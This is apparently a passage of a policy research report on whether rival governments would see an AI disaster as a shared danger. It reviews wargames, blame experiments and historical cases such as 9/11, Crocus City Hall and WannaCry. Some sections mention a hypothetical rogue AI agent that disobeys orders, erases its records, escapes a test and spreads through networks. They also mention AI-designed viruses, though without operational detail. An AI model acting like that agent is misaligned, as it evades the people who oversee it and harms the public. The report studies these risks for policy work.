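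All eleven players in one group were current or former officials, while another group had one official among twelve players. Both kinds of group called cooperation with China vital in the second turn, so the finding does not come only from think-tank analysts, who might be more inclined to favor cooperation.

Other features of the design are also reasons for caution. RAND drew its guest list partly from policymakers who had worked on AI or shown an interest in it, and they are probably more willing than an average cabinet to believe in a rogue agent. The researchers built the scenario around loss of control and changed small details between runs. Most importantly, the players did not vote. Note-takers recorded the discussion, and RAND analysts then picked out the judgements that had most shaped it. "Participants said" may therefore mean nearly everyone in the room, or a few senior people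 whom nobody contradicted.

A one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 came to partly similar conclusions. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how about thirty security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five possible futures for AI. For a future in which AI stays near its present level and misuse is a main danger, the suggested responses are wider adoption of AI and stronger cyber defences. For a future with an uncontrollable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, the suggested response is international cooperation to keep anyone from building it.

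Misuse thus leads to national defences and misalignment to cooperation, but the two futures also differ enormously in how powerful the AI is, so it is hard to tell how much the cause matters. People would presumably want more cooperation against a more powerful system whatever had gone wrong with it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that rival AI powers will probably have to cooperate on the whole range of dangers, including misuse. RAND's players had a spreading attack to stop and concentrated on containing a system that had escaped. The people in Ottawa were planning years ahead, and the Canadian recommendations include preventing the development of dangerous systems anywhere.

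### Engineered viruses and the states that might want them

The results of RAND's largest published exercise on a biological disaster are less hopeful. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, someone has used AI to create a new virus, which escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Meanwhile, several states and armed or criminal groups race to obtain similar weapons.

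The case mixes deliberate misuse with a laboratory accident. It differs from an accident like the blackout with the outdated map because the AI worked and people lost control of what they had made with it. No exercise in this group tests an ordinary accident, in which a deployed product malfunctions and kills people.

According to Shenk and colleagues, the players' advice depended on several judgements. They disagreed over whether AI merely multiplies existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and over whether to restrict AI models or go after particular threat actors. They also had to decide when to escalate and how to deter others. Restricting models targets the technology, and a rival could in principle adopt the same restriction, whereas going after particular people and governments may mean going after the rival itself.

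The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which any government would want in a pandemic. They also wanted to monitor the spread of the weapons and to have more intelligence and counterintelligence, which suggests they put a high value on spying and guarding secrets when rivals were racing for the same weapon. RAND's summary of the findings mentions no back channel or other joint measure with a rival, but it could easily have left such proposals out, so it isn't enough to tell how the players would have treated China.

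RAND built the race for weapons into the scenario, and the players had to accept it. The assumption is reasonable, though, and it raises a problem that the rogue-agent scenario does not. A government might well want an engineered virus, or at least fear that others would get one first, whereas no government would want an AI agent that obeys nobody and seizes factories at random. A disaster caused by such a virus could convince Beijing both that the danger was real and that the weapon worked. Officials could sincerely see a shared danger and still respond by arming themselves, and the outcome would be worse than if they had dismissed the event as an American lapse.

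### Misuse with Chinese participants in the room

The only exercise in this section that brought together people from American and Chinese institutions was also about a virus. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, held it with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists all fourteen participants. Two came from Chinese institutions: Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, and Brian Tse, founder of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The others included the American political scientist Graham Allison, executives from a DNA synthesis company, and the colonel who directs the German armed forces' microbiology institute. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Wolfgang Ischinger, a former German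 ambassador, chaired the discussion.

The scenario had three stages, which NTI called moves. In July 2026, an unusual virus with signs of genetic engineering appears in several cities of Ankovia, a fictional country. A month later, the World Health Organization has declared a pandemic emergency, and investigators have found that an apocalyptic Ankovian group was responsible. The group had posed as a biotechnology start-up and used AI design tools. By August 2027, the virus has killed sixty million people. In this last move, the participants served on an international commission of inquiry and had to recommend how to prevent a recurrence.

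None of the participants favoured waiting to see what happened. They generally agreed that existing bodies, including the Biological Weapons Convention, lacked the necessary expertise and flexibility, but they had little interest in creating entirely new regimes. They most favoured managed access, under which developers of powerful biological design tools check who users are before giving them access. A main finding is that governments need an official international forum where they can assess such risks and coordinate their responses.

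This supports the prediction that rivals agree fairly easily when the culprits are terrorists. But NTI's design removed nearly everything that could divide Washington and Beijing. The terrorists came from an invented country, so neither side could suspect the other of sponsoring them. No American or Chinese company was held responsible for the tools. Investigators found the evidence in the group's compound, which left little room for dispute. The participants were also members of an international commission, whose job was to consider everyone's interests, whereas RAND's players were advising one president.

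The two Chinese participants were also a university scholar and the head of a private organisation. They can talk more freely than a serving official, and what they say does not bind Beijing. Severance and colleagues report the group's conclusions without saying who held which view, so readers cannot tell whether the Chinese participants agreed more or less readily than the Americans.

The agreement was also narrow because the participants' practical proposals were mostly about keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and other malicious users. Two rival governments could carry out most of them without trusting each other any more than before. The participants recognised that the same AI tools could strengthen a state's own biological weapons programme. They saw no practical way to stop a government from using them for this, other than influencing what it wanted to do, because the tools also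 have peaceful uses.

### When the faulty model belongs to one's own side

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that dealt with a different kind of misuse. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks.

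Here the players were responsible for the model doing the harm, a position no one held in Los Angeles or Ankovia. Acting against the developer meant admitting that government oversight had failed and turning on a company the state regarded as a strategic asset. The officials also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they relied on the developer's assessment, which might be biased.

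A minister who does not want to admit the failure at home will be reluctant to admit it to Beijing or Moscow, and one who relies on the company for facts may not know the truth. A rival government may therefore not learn how the criminals got such capable help, which it would need to know to check its own systems.

In the second turn, another developer's open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. The government lost most of its leverage because it could no longer limit the harm by pressuring one company. Such a model should also make the danger look more widely shared.

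The officials did not agree on whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted countries or widely, including with potential adversaries, a question that came up repeatedly. They thought the crisis needed international cooperation but found negotiations too slow to help while it lasted. They spent much of the sessions deciding whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis.

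The European officials faced a simple common enemy, criminals, yet still debated whether to help a rival. RAND's American players, faced with a rogue agent, almost took it for granted that they would help. The cause may explain the difference, but the rogue agent had also spread through every country's networks, while the European scenario involved everyday criminal attacks. The scale of the harm, the players' positions and their nationalities also differed, so nobody can isolate the effect of the cause from this comparison.

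### The seat that nobody took

None of these exercises had players watch a disaster in a rival country and decide what it meant for their own.

| Exercise | Cause in the scenario | Players' position | Participants from a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Unknown, then AI agents acting alone | Government of a victim country | None mentioned |
| Shenk and colleagues | AI-made virus that escapes by accident | US policy during a pandemic and an arms race | None mentioned |
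| Shamir and colleagues | Criminals using a state-backed model | Government that had backed the model | None mentioned |
| Severance and colleagues | Terrorists using AI design tools | International commission, in the last move | Two from Chinese institutions, neither a serving official |

The absence of an onlooker matters because victims and onlookers want different things. The American players, with dead citizens and infected networks, needed China's help, and people who need help tend to find reasons to trust whoever can provide it. An onlooker in Beijing can gain from the other side's trouble and is under no pressure to decide anything that week. We can learn a fair amount from RAND's exercises about when Washington would contact Beijing, but very little about how Beijing would interpret the contact.

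The first turn still suggests how Beijing might react. The players knew that similar attacks had occurred worldwide, which should have made a Chinese operation against the United States look less likely. They still took the possibility of an act of war by China seriously enough to discuss moves around Taiwan. Chinese officials with 26 dead in Shanghai and a vague report of trouble elsewhere would probably be just as suspicious of Washington. If so, each government might be waiting for the other to prove its innocence.

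In the exercise, a facilitator told the players that AI agents were responsible, so nobody had to persuade them. In a real crisis, Beijing would hear this from the United States and would quickly notice that Washington had motives for blaming a machine. The players' cooperation depended on believing the explanation, but RAND did not test whether they would. Its researchers plan variants in which players can analyse and attribute the attack themselves, which would help with the technical half of the problem. An equally useful variant would give players a statement from Beijing and no means of checking it.

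The players also faced no political consequences for their choices. RAND asked them to represent the interests of their assigned posts without being bound by them. A participant could recommend sharing network data with China in a two-hour session, while a real cabinet member might have to defend that decision before Congress and the press soon after the deaths. Officials in a real crisis would probably cooperate less than these players did, at least in public. The gap might be smaller in private, which is one reason the players' wish for a back channel is more believable than a wish for a treaty would have been. The European sessions came closest to including political consequences, through the national champion, and the officials in those sessions hesitated.

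Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as preparedness, not forecasting what governments will do, and they are good at showing which facts officials would ask for. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security recommended a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might step in to stop China's AI development, alongside diplomatic channels with Beijing (CNAS 2026). The players would again be deciding for Washington, so this exercise would not show how rival governments would decide either.

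A better test would need only modest changes. Researchers could ask people with experience of the Chinese government to play its leadership, and tell every group about the same American blackout, which killed eighty people. Some groups would hear Washington blame an extortion gang, others a faulty maintenance agent, and others an agent that had broken out of a test. Each group would hold a recorded vote on whether to inspect China's own grid, without confirmation that Washington was telling the truth. With enough groups for each version, a difference in the votes would have to come from the stated cause, since everything else would be the same.

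## Survey experiments on blaming machines and people

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a single fact better than the exercises did. Researchers divide people at random, give each group the same short story with one detail changed, and compare the answers. They usually report an effect size, *d*, which is the gap between the groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. At a *d* of 0.25, a random member of the higher-scoring group gives a higher answer than a random member of the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

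A machine that seems to act by itself might make people more afraid of AI in general and less likely to blame its owner. Both effects would help a foreign observer see a shared danger. If only the first holds, an official in Beijing can fear the technology and still condemn the American company.

### Fear of a machine that acts by itself

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional office assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In one version, Corion cannot switch itself on. In the other, it switches itself on when a breeze cools the room, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. Participants in the first experiment rated Corion's autonomy at 12 out of 100 in the first version and 75 in the second.

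In that experiment, with 254 people, those who read about the autonomous Corion agreed more strongly that AI may be harmful (*d* = 0.28). The statements were about robots and AIs in general, so participants were extending a judgement about one assistant to the whole technology, as a government would have to do to see an AI disaster as a shared danger. The effect was smaller in the third experiment, with 741 people (*d* of about 0.24), and the fourth, with 1,451 people (about 0.11). These two figures are converted from the published test statistics. The second experiment did not vary autonomy.

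Support for banning advanced AI did not change measurably in any of the three experiments. In the largest, the uncertainty was only about a tenth of a standard deviation either way, so a large effect on that measure is very unlikely. But the measure was a poor fit, because one of its three questions was about banning AI-enhanced humans and another was about banning the development of sentient AI. Neither ban would be an obvious response to a runaway office assistant. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study, however, in which describing a robot as autonomous raised support for halting robotics research.

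Answers about policy also varied between experiments. Describing Corion as able to feel raised support for bans in the second experiment (*d* = 0.30), lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. A single survey showing that a misalignment disaster makes people want new rules would therefore be weak evidence.

The story was also very mild. At worst, Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime. A blackout that kills eighty people might frighten readers far more, but these experiments cannot show how much of that fear would come from the machine's autonomy.

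Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether wording alone changes how people see AI, using 815 US residents. Most of them read articles about AI systems in one of two versions. One used human terms, for example that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the underlying mechanisms. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, and said whether humans might lose control of AI. The human terms had little or no effect on the rankings or on views about losing control.

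A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing, but they held users and developers about as responsible as before. This part had no comparison group, only the same people's earlier answers. Still, the results suggest that foreign readers would respond more to an account of what an agent did than to the word "rogue". They are also weak evidence against the worry that such words alone divert blame from managers, at least after one reading.

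### Whether the machine's autonomy excuses its owner

*We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (World Economic Forum, 2019) reports an experiment in which 164 people read about workplace accidents and tended to blame a robot only if they believed it was autonomous. Kneer, a philosopher at the University of Zürich, finds people's willingness to blame machines disconcerting because it could shift blame from owners, users and designers to their systems. The same shift might be useful between rival states, since a government that blames the owner less has more reason to look at the technology.

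Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested whether that shift happens. In their first study, 145 internet users from North America and Britain read about accidents in which either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine" injured someone, such as a factory worker impaled in the shoulder by a metal rod. They blamed the robot more than the machine by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. They blamed the manager responsible for safety equally in both cases, though the uncertainty in the result allows for a drop of less than a tenth of a point. In a second study, 143 people again blamed robots more.

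Their third study, with 282 people, was about a military robot that fires during a raid and fatally wounds a girl. Participants blamed the robot more when it had better sensors and less human oversight, averaging 3.53 against 2.95 (*d* = 0.33). Blame for the commanding officer was almost identical, at 5.02 and 5.03. Blame for the technical operator fell slightly, from 4.90 to 4.73, which could easily be chance.

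Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, reached a different result in three experiments on a representative sample of the American public. When a drone strike killed civilians by mistake, people blamed the military operator less the more autonomous the machine was. The results probably differ partly because participants considered different ranges of autonomy. Zwald and colleagues' cases ranged from full human control to full machine control, and an operator who controls nothing has an obvious excuse. In Dawtry and Callan's story, the officer ordered the operator to deploy the robot in both versions, so neither person could say the robot had acted without them.

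In research that Dawtry and Callan review, people blame the person in the driving seat less and the manufacturer more when a car drives itself. In one study, autonomy also increased blame for the government.

| Who might be at fault | Effect of greater machine autonomy on blame | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Rises by about a third of a standard deviation | Dawtry and Callan, military robot |
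| The person at the controls | Falls in one set of experiments, no clear change in another | Zwald and colleagues; Dawtry and Callan |
| The manager or commanding officer | No clear change | Dawtry and Callan |
| The manufacturer and the government | Rises | Driverless-car research |

The last row matters most for relations between governments. If an American agent blacks out a city, officials in Beijing will care less about the engineer at the utility than about the company that built the agent and the government that allowed its use. The experiments suggest that an agent's autonomy may lead people to excuse the engineer and focus more on the company and Washington, which would favour reading the blackout as a rival's lapse. However, the evidence for this increased focus comes from cars, where manufacturers are already familiar targets for lawsuits.

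Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, offer some support for the more hopeful possibility. Their participants judged humans and machines in driving, medicine and military decisions, and blamed whichever broke a norm. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. An agent that disobeys an order and erases the record has broken a norm, so it might draw some blame away from its developer. But the people who let it get past the barrier may have broken a norm too, and a rival would probably focus on them.

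These participants were all judging strangers, and none had to judge a company from a country they regarded as an enemy. Jervis's work suggests that officials would judge a rival's company more harshly, perhaps because they saw it as an arm of the rival government, and an experiment about a car crash cannot measure that suspicion.

### Drones, crews and the wish to retaliate

Anger at a loss may matter more to a government than any judgement about blame. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this difference by randomly dividing 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had half an hour to plan the American response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an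 American reconnaissance aircraft.

Four teams had lost a Predator drone and three had lost a plane with its crew of four. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three of the others did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team concluded. Seven teams is a tiny sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three whose crews died is 1 in 35.

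A survey of 158 American military officers had a similar result. The officers chose among five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike, and on average preferred milder ones after losing a drone than after losing a crewed plane. This held even when the plane's pilot survived, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

In these studies the machine was the target, and human soldiers did the harm in every version. The studies therefore can't show whether officials forgive an attack more readily when an AI carried it out. But they show that a country's losses can strongly affect its response even when the attacker's conduct is identical. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers and one that kills eighty people could provoke very different reactions simply because the losses differ.

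CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* is the only study in this group that compares countries. In 2016, respondents were asked whether they would approve of shooting down an opponent's next military plane after their own side lost an aircraft. Among 259 Americans, 23% of those told that the lost aircraft was a drone approved, compared with 64% of those told that it was crewed. A separate sample of 656 experts, nearly half of them with military service, answered much as the American public did. Among 263 people in India, the gap was not statistically significant, and Indians were considerably more willing than Americans to escalate over a drone. CNAS suggests that Indians are more used to clashes across a disputed border. If so, an event that looks minor to Americans may look serious to a public with a different history.

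### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments presents the same disaster in all three versions, as misuse, accident and misalignment, and none reports results for Chinese or Russian respondents, let alone officials. The study about the man whose AI system hacked a bank covers misuse and misalignment, but it measures whom people see as the cause, which they can judge without deciding whether the same thing could happen in their own country.

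A direct test would need many participants because the effects are likely to be small. The usual formula for comparing two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where *n* is the number of people in each group. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in either direction. The figure 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, which statisticians call 80% power. For a *d* of 0.25, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0625, or about 250 people per group. Three causes would therefore need about 750 people.

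This is a minimum. Comparing misuse, accident and misalignment in pairs gives three chances of a false alarm, and a common correction for that raises the total to about 1,000. If the true effect were only 0.11, as in the largest Corion experiment, each group would need about 1,300 people.

A commercial survey panel can supply these numbers from the general public, but serving officials are scarce. Even a sample the size of Lin-Greenberg's, 158 officers, would reliably detect only differences of about 0.55 standard deviations or more if split among three causes. He also treats each team as one observation, because officials decide in groups. Counted that way, 250 observations per cause would require 750 teams, or 3,000 officials in teams of four.

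Researchers could reduce the number of officials they need by showing each one several stories. Dawtry and Callan did this in their first two studies, where each person read eight accident stories, four involving a robot and four a machine. About 145 people were enough to detect effects of 0.23, whereas their third study, which showed each person one version, needed 282 to detect 0.33. But an official who reads about three blackouts, each with a different cause, may guess the study's purpose and give the answers that policy requires.

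Alternatively, researchers could look only for large differences. Suppose 70% of teams told of a misalignment disaster voted to inspect their own grid, compared with 20% of those told of misuse. Roughly a dozen teams per cause, or fewer than 150 people in all, would be enough to detect this difference. If the researchers found no difference, a smaller one could still exist.

Getting honest answers from officials may be harder than recruiting them. Chinese or Russian officials would have reason to suspect that a foreign researcher's questions were an intelligence operation, and to repeat their government's position. Lin-Greenberg set his games in fictional countries so that military officers could play without revealing secrets. In a study of AI disasters, this would remove the distrust the study needs to examine, because officials in Beijing would not distrust a fictional country as they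 distrust Washington.

Ordinary citizens are easier to reach than officials, and the CNAS results suggest they could be useful stand-ins. American experts and the American public answered its question about retaliation in nearly the same way, while the Indian public differed from both. If reactions to AI disasters follow that pattern, a survey of 750 ordinary Chinese adults would be a better guide to Beijing's likely reaction than a survey of 750 American officials.

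## How rivals read earlier attacks and accidents outside AI

Governments have often interpreted disasters that involved a rival, and their votes, speeches and orders are on record. Six cases from outside AI show how much the cause mattered. Three were deliberate attacks: the hijackings of 11 September 2001, the WannaCry computer worm of 2017, and the 2024 massacre at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. Three were accidents: an anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019, and a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike that disabled millions of computers in 2024.

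### 11 September 2001: agreement in seventeen days

On 11 September 2001, the Islamist group al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. When the UN Security Council met the next day, China's ambassador, Wang Yingfan, called the attacks an open challenge to the whole international community, and Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, called them a "brazen challenge to all humankind". The State Department's office of International Information Programs collected their statements.

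On 28 September 2001 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliges every UN member to cut off terrorists' money, deny them shelter and help other states investigate them. The resolution also created a committee to monitor compliance, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). All fifteen Council members voted for it, including China and Russia, which could each have vetoed it (UN Security Council, 2001).

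Some of the responses went beyond voting. On 24 September, President Putin said that Russia would increase its support for the Northern Alliance, the main Afghan force fighting the Taliban, who were sheltering bin Laden. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that he was ready to supply weapons and had agreed his position with Russia's Central Asian allies. From November 2003, the UN's aviation agency required airlines in all its member countries, including China and Russia, to fit large passenger jets with reinforced cockpit doors. That rule is good evidence that governments saw the attacks as a shared danger, because it cost their own airlines money and addressed the weakness that the hijackers had used.

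Neither government disputed in public that al-Qaeda was responsible, and Russian leaders had believed in the danger before the attacks. *Extremists and Bandits*, a paper from the PONARS Eurasia network of scholars, describes Putin as one of the first leaders to raise the alarm about terrorist training camps in Afghanistan. In December 2000, Moscow had joined Washington in supporting UN sanctions against the Taliban. Jervis's work suggests that people most easily accept evidence that confirms what they already think, as the attacks did for Russian officials.

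Agreement also helped Russia and China at home, where Russia was fighting separatists in Chechnya and China faced unrest among Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In October 2001, Chinese state media reported that Putin and the Chinese leader Jiang Zemin had agreed that terrorism in both places was part of international terrorism, according to *Widening the Definition of Terrorism* from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. The foundation took this as a message that Washington should stop criticising China's methods if it wanted Chinese help. Liu's *After 9/11*, a history of how China used the global campaign against terrorism to strengthen its own, notes that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had already asked for an end to "double standards" a week after the attacks.

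Resolution 1373 made this easier because it did not define terrorism, so each government could apply it to its own enemies. A year after the attacks, Russia claimed in a statement circulated by the UN Security Council (2002) that people who had helped prepare them were hiding in Georgia, a neighbour with which it was in dispute, and demanded their extradition.

The agreement had limits from the start. Yuan (2001), in *The War on Terrorism*, notes that two weeks after the attacks, critics were complaining that China had not clearly endorsed military action. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Offers Limited Assistance to U.S.-Led Antiterrorism Coalition* suggests that Putin may have been offering Russia's help in exchange for more Western tolerance of Russian operations in the Caucasus. He also wanted the United Nations to have a larger role.

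A sceptic could therefore say that Moscow and Beijing chose the cause that suited them. The record cannot settle this, since their beliefs and interests favoured the same explanation. Russia was fighting in Chechnya when Putin first warned about the Afghan camps, so even his early warnings served Russia's interests. In October 2001, Putin and President Bush jointly declared that terrorism threatened both their countries and the whole international community (American Presidency Project, *Joint Statement on Counterterrorism*, 2001). Two days earlier, Jiang had announced a consensus with Bush on counterterrorism (Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference With President Jiang Zemin of China in Shanghai*, 2001).

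If terrorists used an AI model to cause a disaster, the same incentives could lead governments to adopt a resolution against terrorist use of AI within weeks. Each government could then decide which of its opponents counted as terrorists.

### Crocus City Hall: a warning taken for blackmail

On 22 March 2024, four gunmen shot people waiting for a rock concert at Crocus City Hall and set the building on fire. AP's *Russian court convicts 19 people over deadly 2024 Moscow concert hall attack* (2026) puts the toll at 149 dead and more than 600 wounded. The Islamic State's Afghan branch, ISIS-K, claimed responsibility, and the Russian authorities identified the gunmen as citizens of Tajikistan. As in 2001, the attackers were Islamist terrorists, but this time Moscow blamed a rival state.

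The United States had tried to prevent the attack on Crocus City Hall in Moscow. The American "duty to warn" policy calls for officials to share information about threats to innocent people, whoever governs them. Brucker (2024), in *On the Terrorist Attack at the Crocus City Hall in Moscow*, says that Washington warned the Russian security services on 7 March and accurately identified the threat to concerts in Moscow. Brucker was the senior American diplomat at the OSCE, a European security organisation to which both countries belong. The US embassy also told Americans to avoid concerts and other large gatherings for 48 hours, according to DW's *Moscow* (2024). Brucker dates this public alert to 8 March, while press reports give 7 March.

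On 19 March, three days before the gunmen struck, Putin told the leaders of the FSB, Russia's security service, that the Western warnings resembled "outright blackmail" and an attempt to destabilise Russian society (Kyiv Independent, *Comments show Putin dismissed Western warnings of Moscow attack as blackmail*).

His suspicion had some basis. The 48 hours had passed without an attack, and the warning had come shortly before a Russian presidential election. Brucker says the public alert may have deterred the gunmen from attacking on 8 March, but a warning that deters an attack looks like a false alarm to anyone who already distrusts the sender.

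Russia had also once warned the United States. In March 2011, the FSB told the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, but the Americans failed to stop him from bombing the Boston Marathon with his brother two years later. The Egmont Institute, a Belgian research organisation, uses the case to argue that the change in Moscow's attitude matters more than the failure to prevent an attack. Russian officials were now mocking American warnings, and one of the last lines of communication between the two capitals was weakening. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 will have the same weakness if one side takes the other's warnings for manipulation.

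After the 2024 Moscow concert attack, Washington presented ISIS as a danger to both countries, but Moscow rejected that view. In *Statement from Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre on the Terrorist Attack in Moscow*, Jean-Pierre (2024) called ISIS "a common terrorist enemy that must be defeated everywhere". Two days later, Putin conceded that radical Islamists had carried out the attack. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says 'Radical Islamists' Behind Moscow Concert Attack* (2024), he also asked who was waiting for the gunmen in Ukraine and accused the United States of trying to convince other countries that Kyiv was not involved.

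Two months after the attack, FSB head Alexander Bortnikov admitted that ISIS-K had coordinated it over the internet. He still claimed that Ukrainian military intelligence was directly involved, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Russia, Jihadism, and Putin's Ukraine Obsession*. When a Moscow court convicted nineteen people in March 2026, investigators maintained that the attack had served the interests of Ukraine's leadership. Ukraine denies involvement.

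Russia's case for Ukrainian involvement rests on a few pieces of evidence, which Lukashevich (2024), Russia's representative to the OSCE, set out in *On the barbaric terrorist attack against civilians in Crocus City Hall*. He said the police had caught the gunmen near the Ukrainian border, and the men had confessed that they were going to Kyiv for their reward. He also asked how many ISIS terrorists, who usually mean to die, had ever fled to Ukraine.

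The gunmen's flight toward Ukraine needs explaining, but they may have gone that way because Russian police could not follow them across the border. The confessions are much weaker evidence. The gunmen appeared in court with signs of severe beatings, and prisoners treated like this may name whomever their interrogators want named. They would probably have said the same thing whether or not Ukraine was involved, so their confessions should barely change an outsider's opinion.

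*Punishing the Crocus perpetrators* (2026), by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, reports that the only public evidence of a Ukrainian connection is the gunmen's account of a handler called Saifullo, who they said told them that a "Ukrainian state entity" had ordered the attack. Neither the investigators nor the court records establish who he is or whether he exists. Putin suggested the connection within days of the attack, but it entered the case materials only a year later. A sceptic would expect that sequence from officials who choose a cause to suit their policy.

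Many Russians accepted the official account. Re: Russia's *The War of Narratives* (2024) compares two polls from the second half of April 2024, in which about 65% of respondents blamed Ukraine, the West or both. Another 13–15% blamed Islamist extremists or forces inside Russia, and most of the rest could not choose. In one of the polls, 70–75% of government supporters gave the official account, while 40–60% of opponents rejected it and 20–40% were prepared to accept it. Opponents may be less willing to talk to pollsters, so the true split could be closer.

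A Carnegie Endowment podcast asked whether Putin's inner circle truly believed that Ukraine had planned the massacre, and nobody outside that circle can be sure. Putin had good reasons to blame Ukraine whether or not he believed this. He had publicly dismissed a warning that proved correct, and in PBS's *Putin attempts to deflect blame for Moscow attack onto Ukraine* the Russia analyst Mark Galeotti describes the attack as a major blow to Putin's image as the country's tough defender. PISM, a Polish research institute, argues in *Russia Shifts Counter Terrorism into War Propaganda* (2024) that blaming Ukraine was meant to raise support for the war and for Putin's regime. It adds that Russia's focus on Ukraine and the West was making real terrorist networks harder to find.

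If that is right, interpreting the event as a hostile act protected the government politically but left the country less safe. Yet after accusing Western governments of using ISIS and al-Qaeda as tools, Lukashevich ended his speech by calling terrorism "a common threat to all", almost the same words the White House had used to mean the opposite.

Russia's position had also changed since 2001, when it was an onlooker with little to lose by sympathising and its relations with Washington were improving. In 2024 it was the victim, and it was fighting a country that the United States was arming. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the war from the effect of being the victim.

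### WannaCry: the weapon that came from a rival's secret stockpile

On 12 May 2017, a self-copying program called WannaCry began locking computers and demanding payment to release them. It hit some 150 countries. It spread using EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published a month earlier. In December 2017 the United States and Britain blamed hackers working for North Korea. The case closely resembles the misuse of a stolen AI model, because outsiders used a dangerous tool that an American institution had built and lost.

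The WannaCry attack also hit Russia, where the interior ministry lost the use of about a thousand computers. Three days after the attack, journalists in Beijing asked Putin about it. In the Kremlin's *Replies to journalists' questions* (2017), he calls the damage to Russia insubstantial and says Microsoft has blamed US security agencies. He warns that genies let out of bottles, particularly those made in secret laboratories, can turn on their creators.

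Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had made the narrower criticism that American intelligence agencies were stockpiling code that hackers could use, DW reported. Translations of Putin's answer differ on what he said Microsoft had claimed. In the Reuters version carried by NDTV (2017), he says Microsoft traced the initial source of the virus to the US intelligence services, which was a fair account of Smith's criticism. In the Kremlin's English version, he says Microsoft named "the culprits", which suggests that the Americans carried out the attack.

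Other Russians did suspect a deliberate American attack. WGBH's *A new cyber cold war unfolds* (2017) describes online theories that the NSA was taking revenge for Russian interference in the American election. Mikhail Delyagin, who ran a research institute on globalisation, thought it logical that a cyberattack would follow American threats of one. But Anton Nossik, a leading figure of the Russian internet, called such accusations "terribly funny".

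Putin settled on blaming an American lapse. This was easy to believe because the tool was American and an American company had said so. Criticism from a rival's own industry is some of the best evidence a government can find against that rival. If criminals misused a model stolen from an American laboratory, other American companies would probably criticise the laboratory's security, and Beijing could quote them.

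He also called for discussions "at a serious political level" and a system of protection against such attacks, according to TASS's *Putin concerned about cyber attacks* (2017). Judged by conduct, though, this is weak evidence that he saw a shared danger. Russia had proposed a cybersecurity agreement to Washington the year before, so he was using the attack to promote that proposal and remind his audience that the Americans had rejected it.

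Events six weeks later weaken it further. On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies across the world, partly through EternalBlue. The United States and Britain attributed it to the Russian military, and Russia denied it. If they were right, the Russian state had used the same tool that Putin had complained about. RAND's exercise on an engineered virus raised the same possibility, that a government could recognise a weapon as a danger to itself and still want it.

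### Sverdlovsk: an accident that exposed a weapons programme

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the laboratory, which would mean the Soviet Union was making anthrax for war. The Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries had joined, had banned such weapons since 1975.

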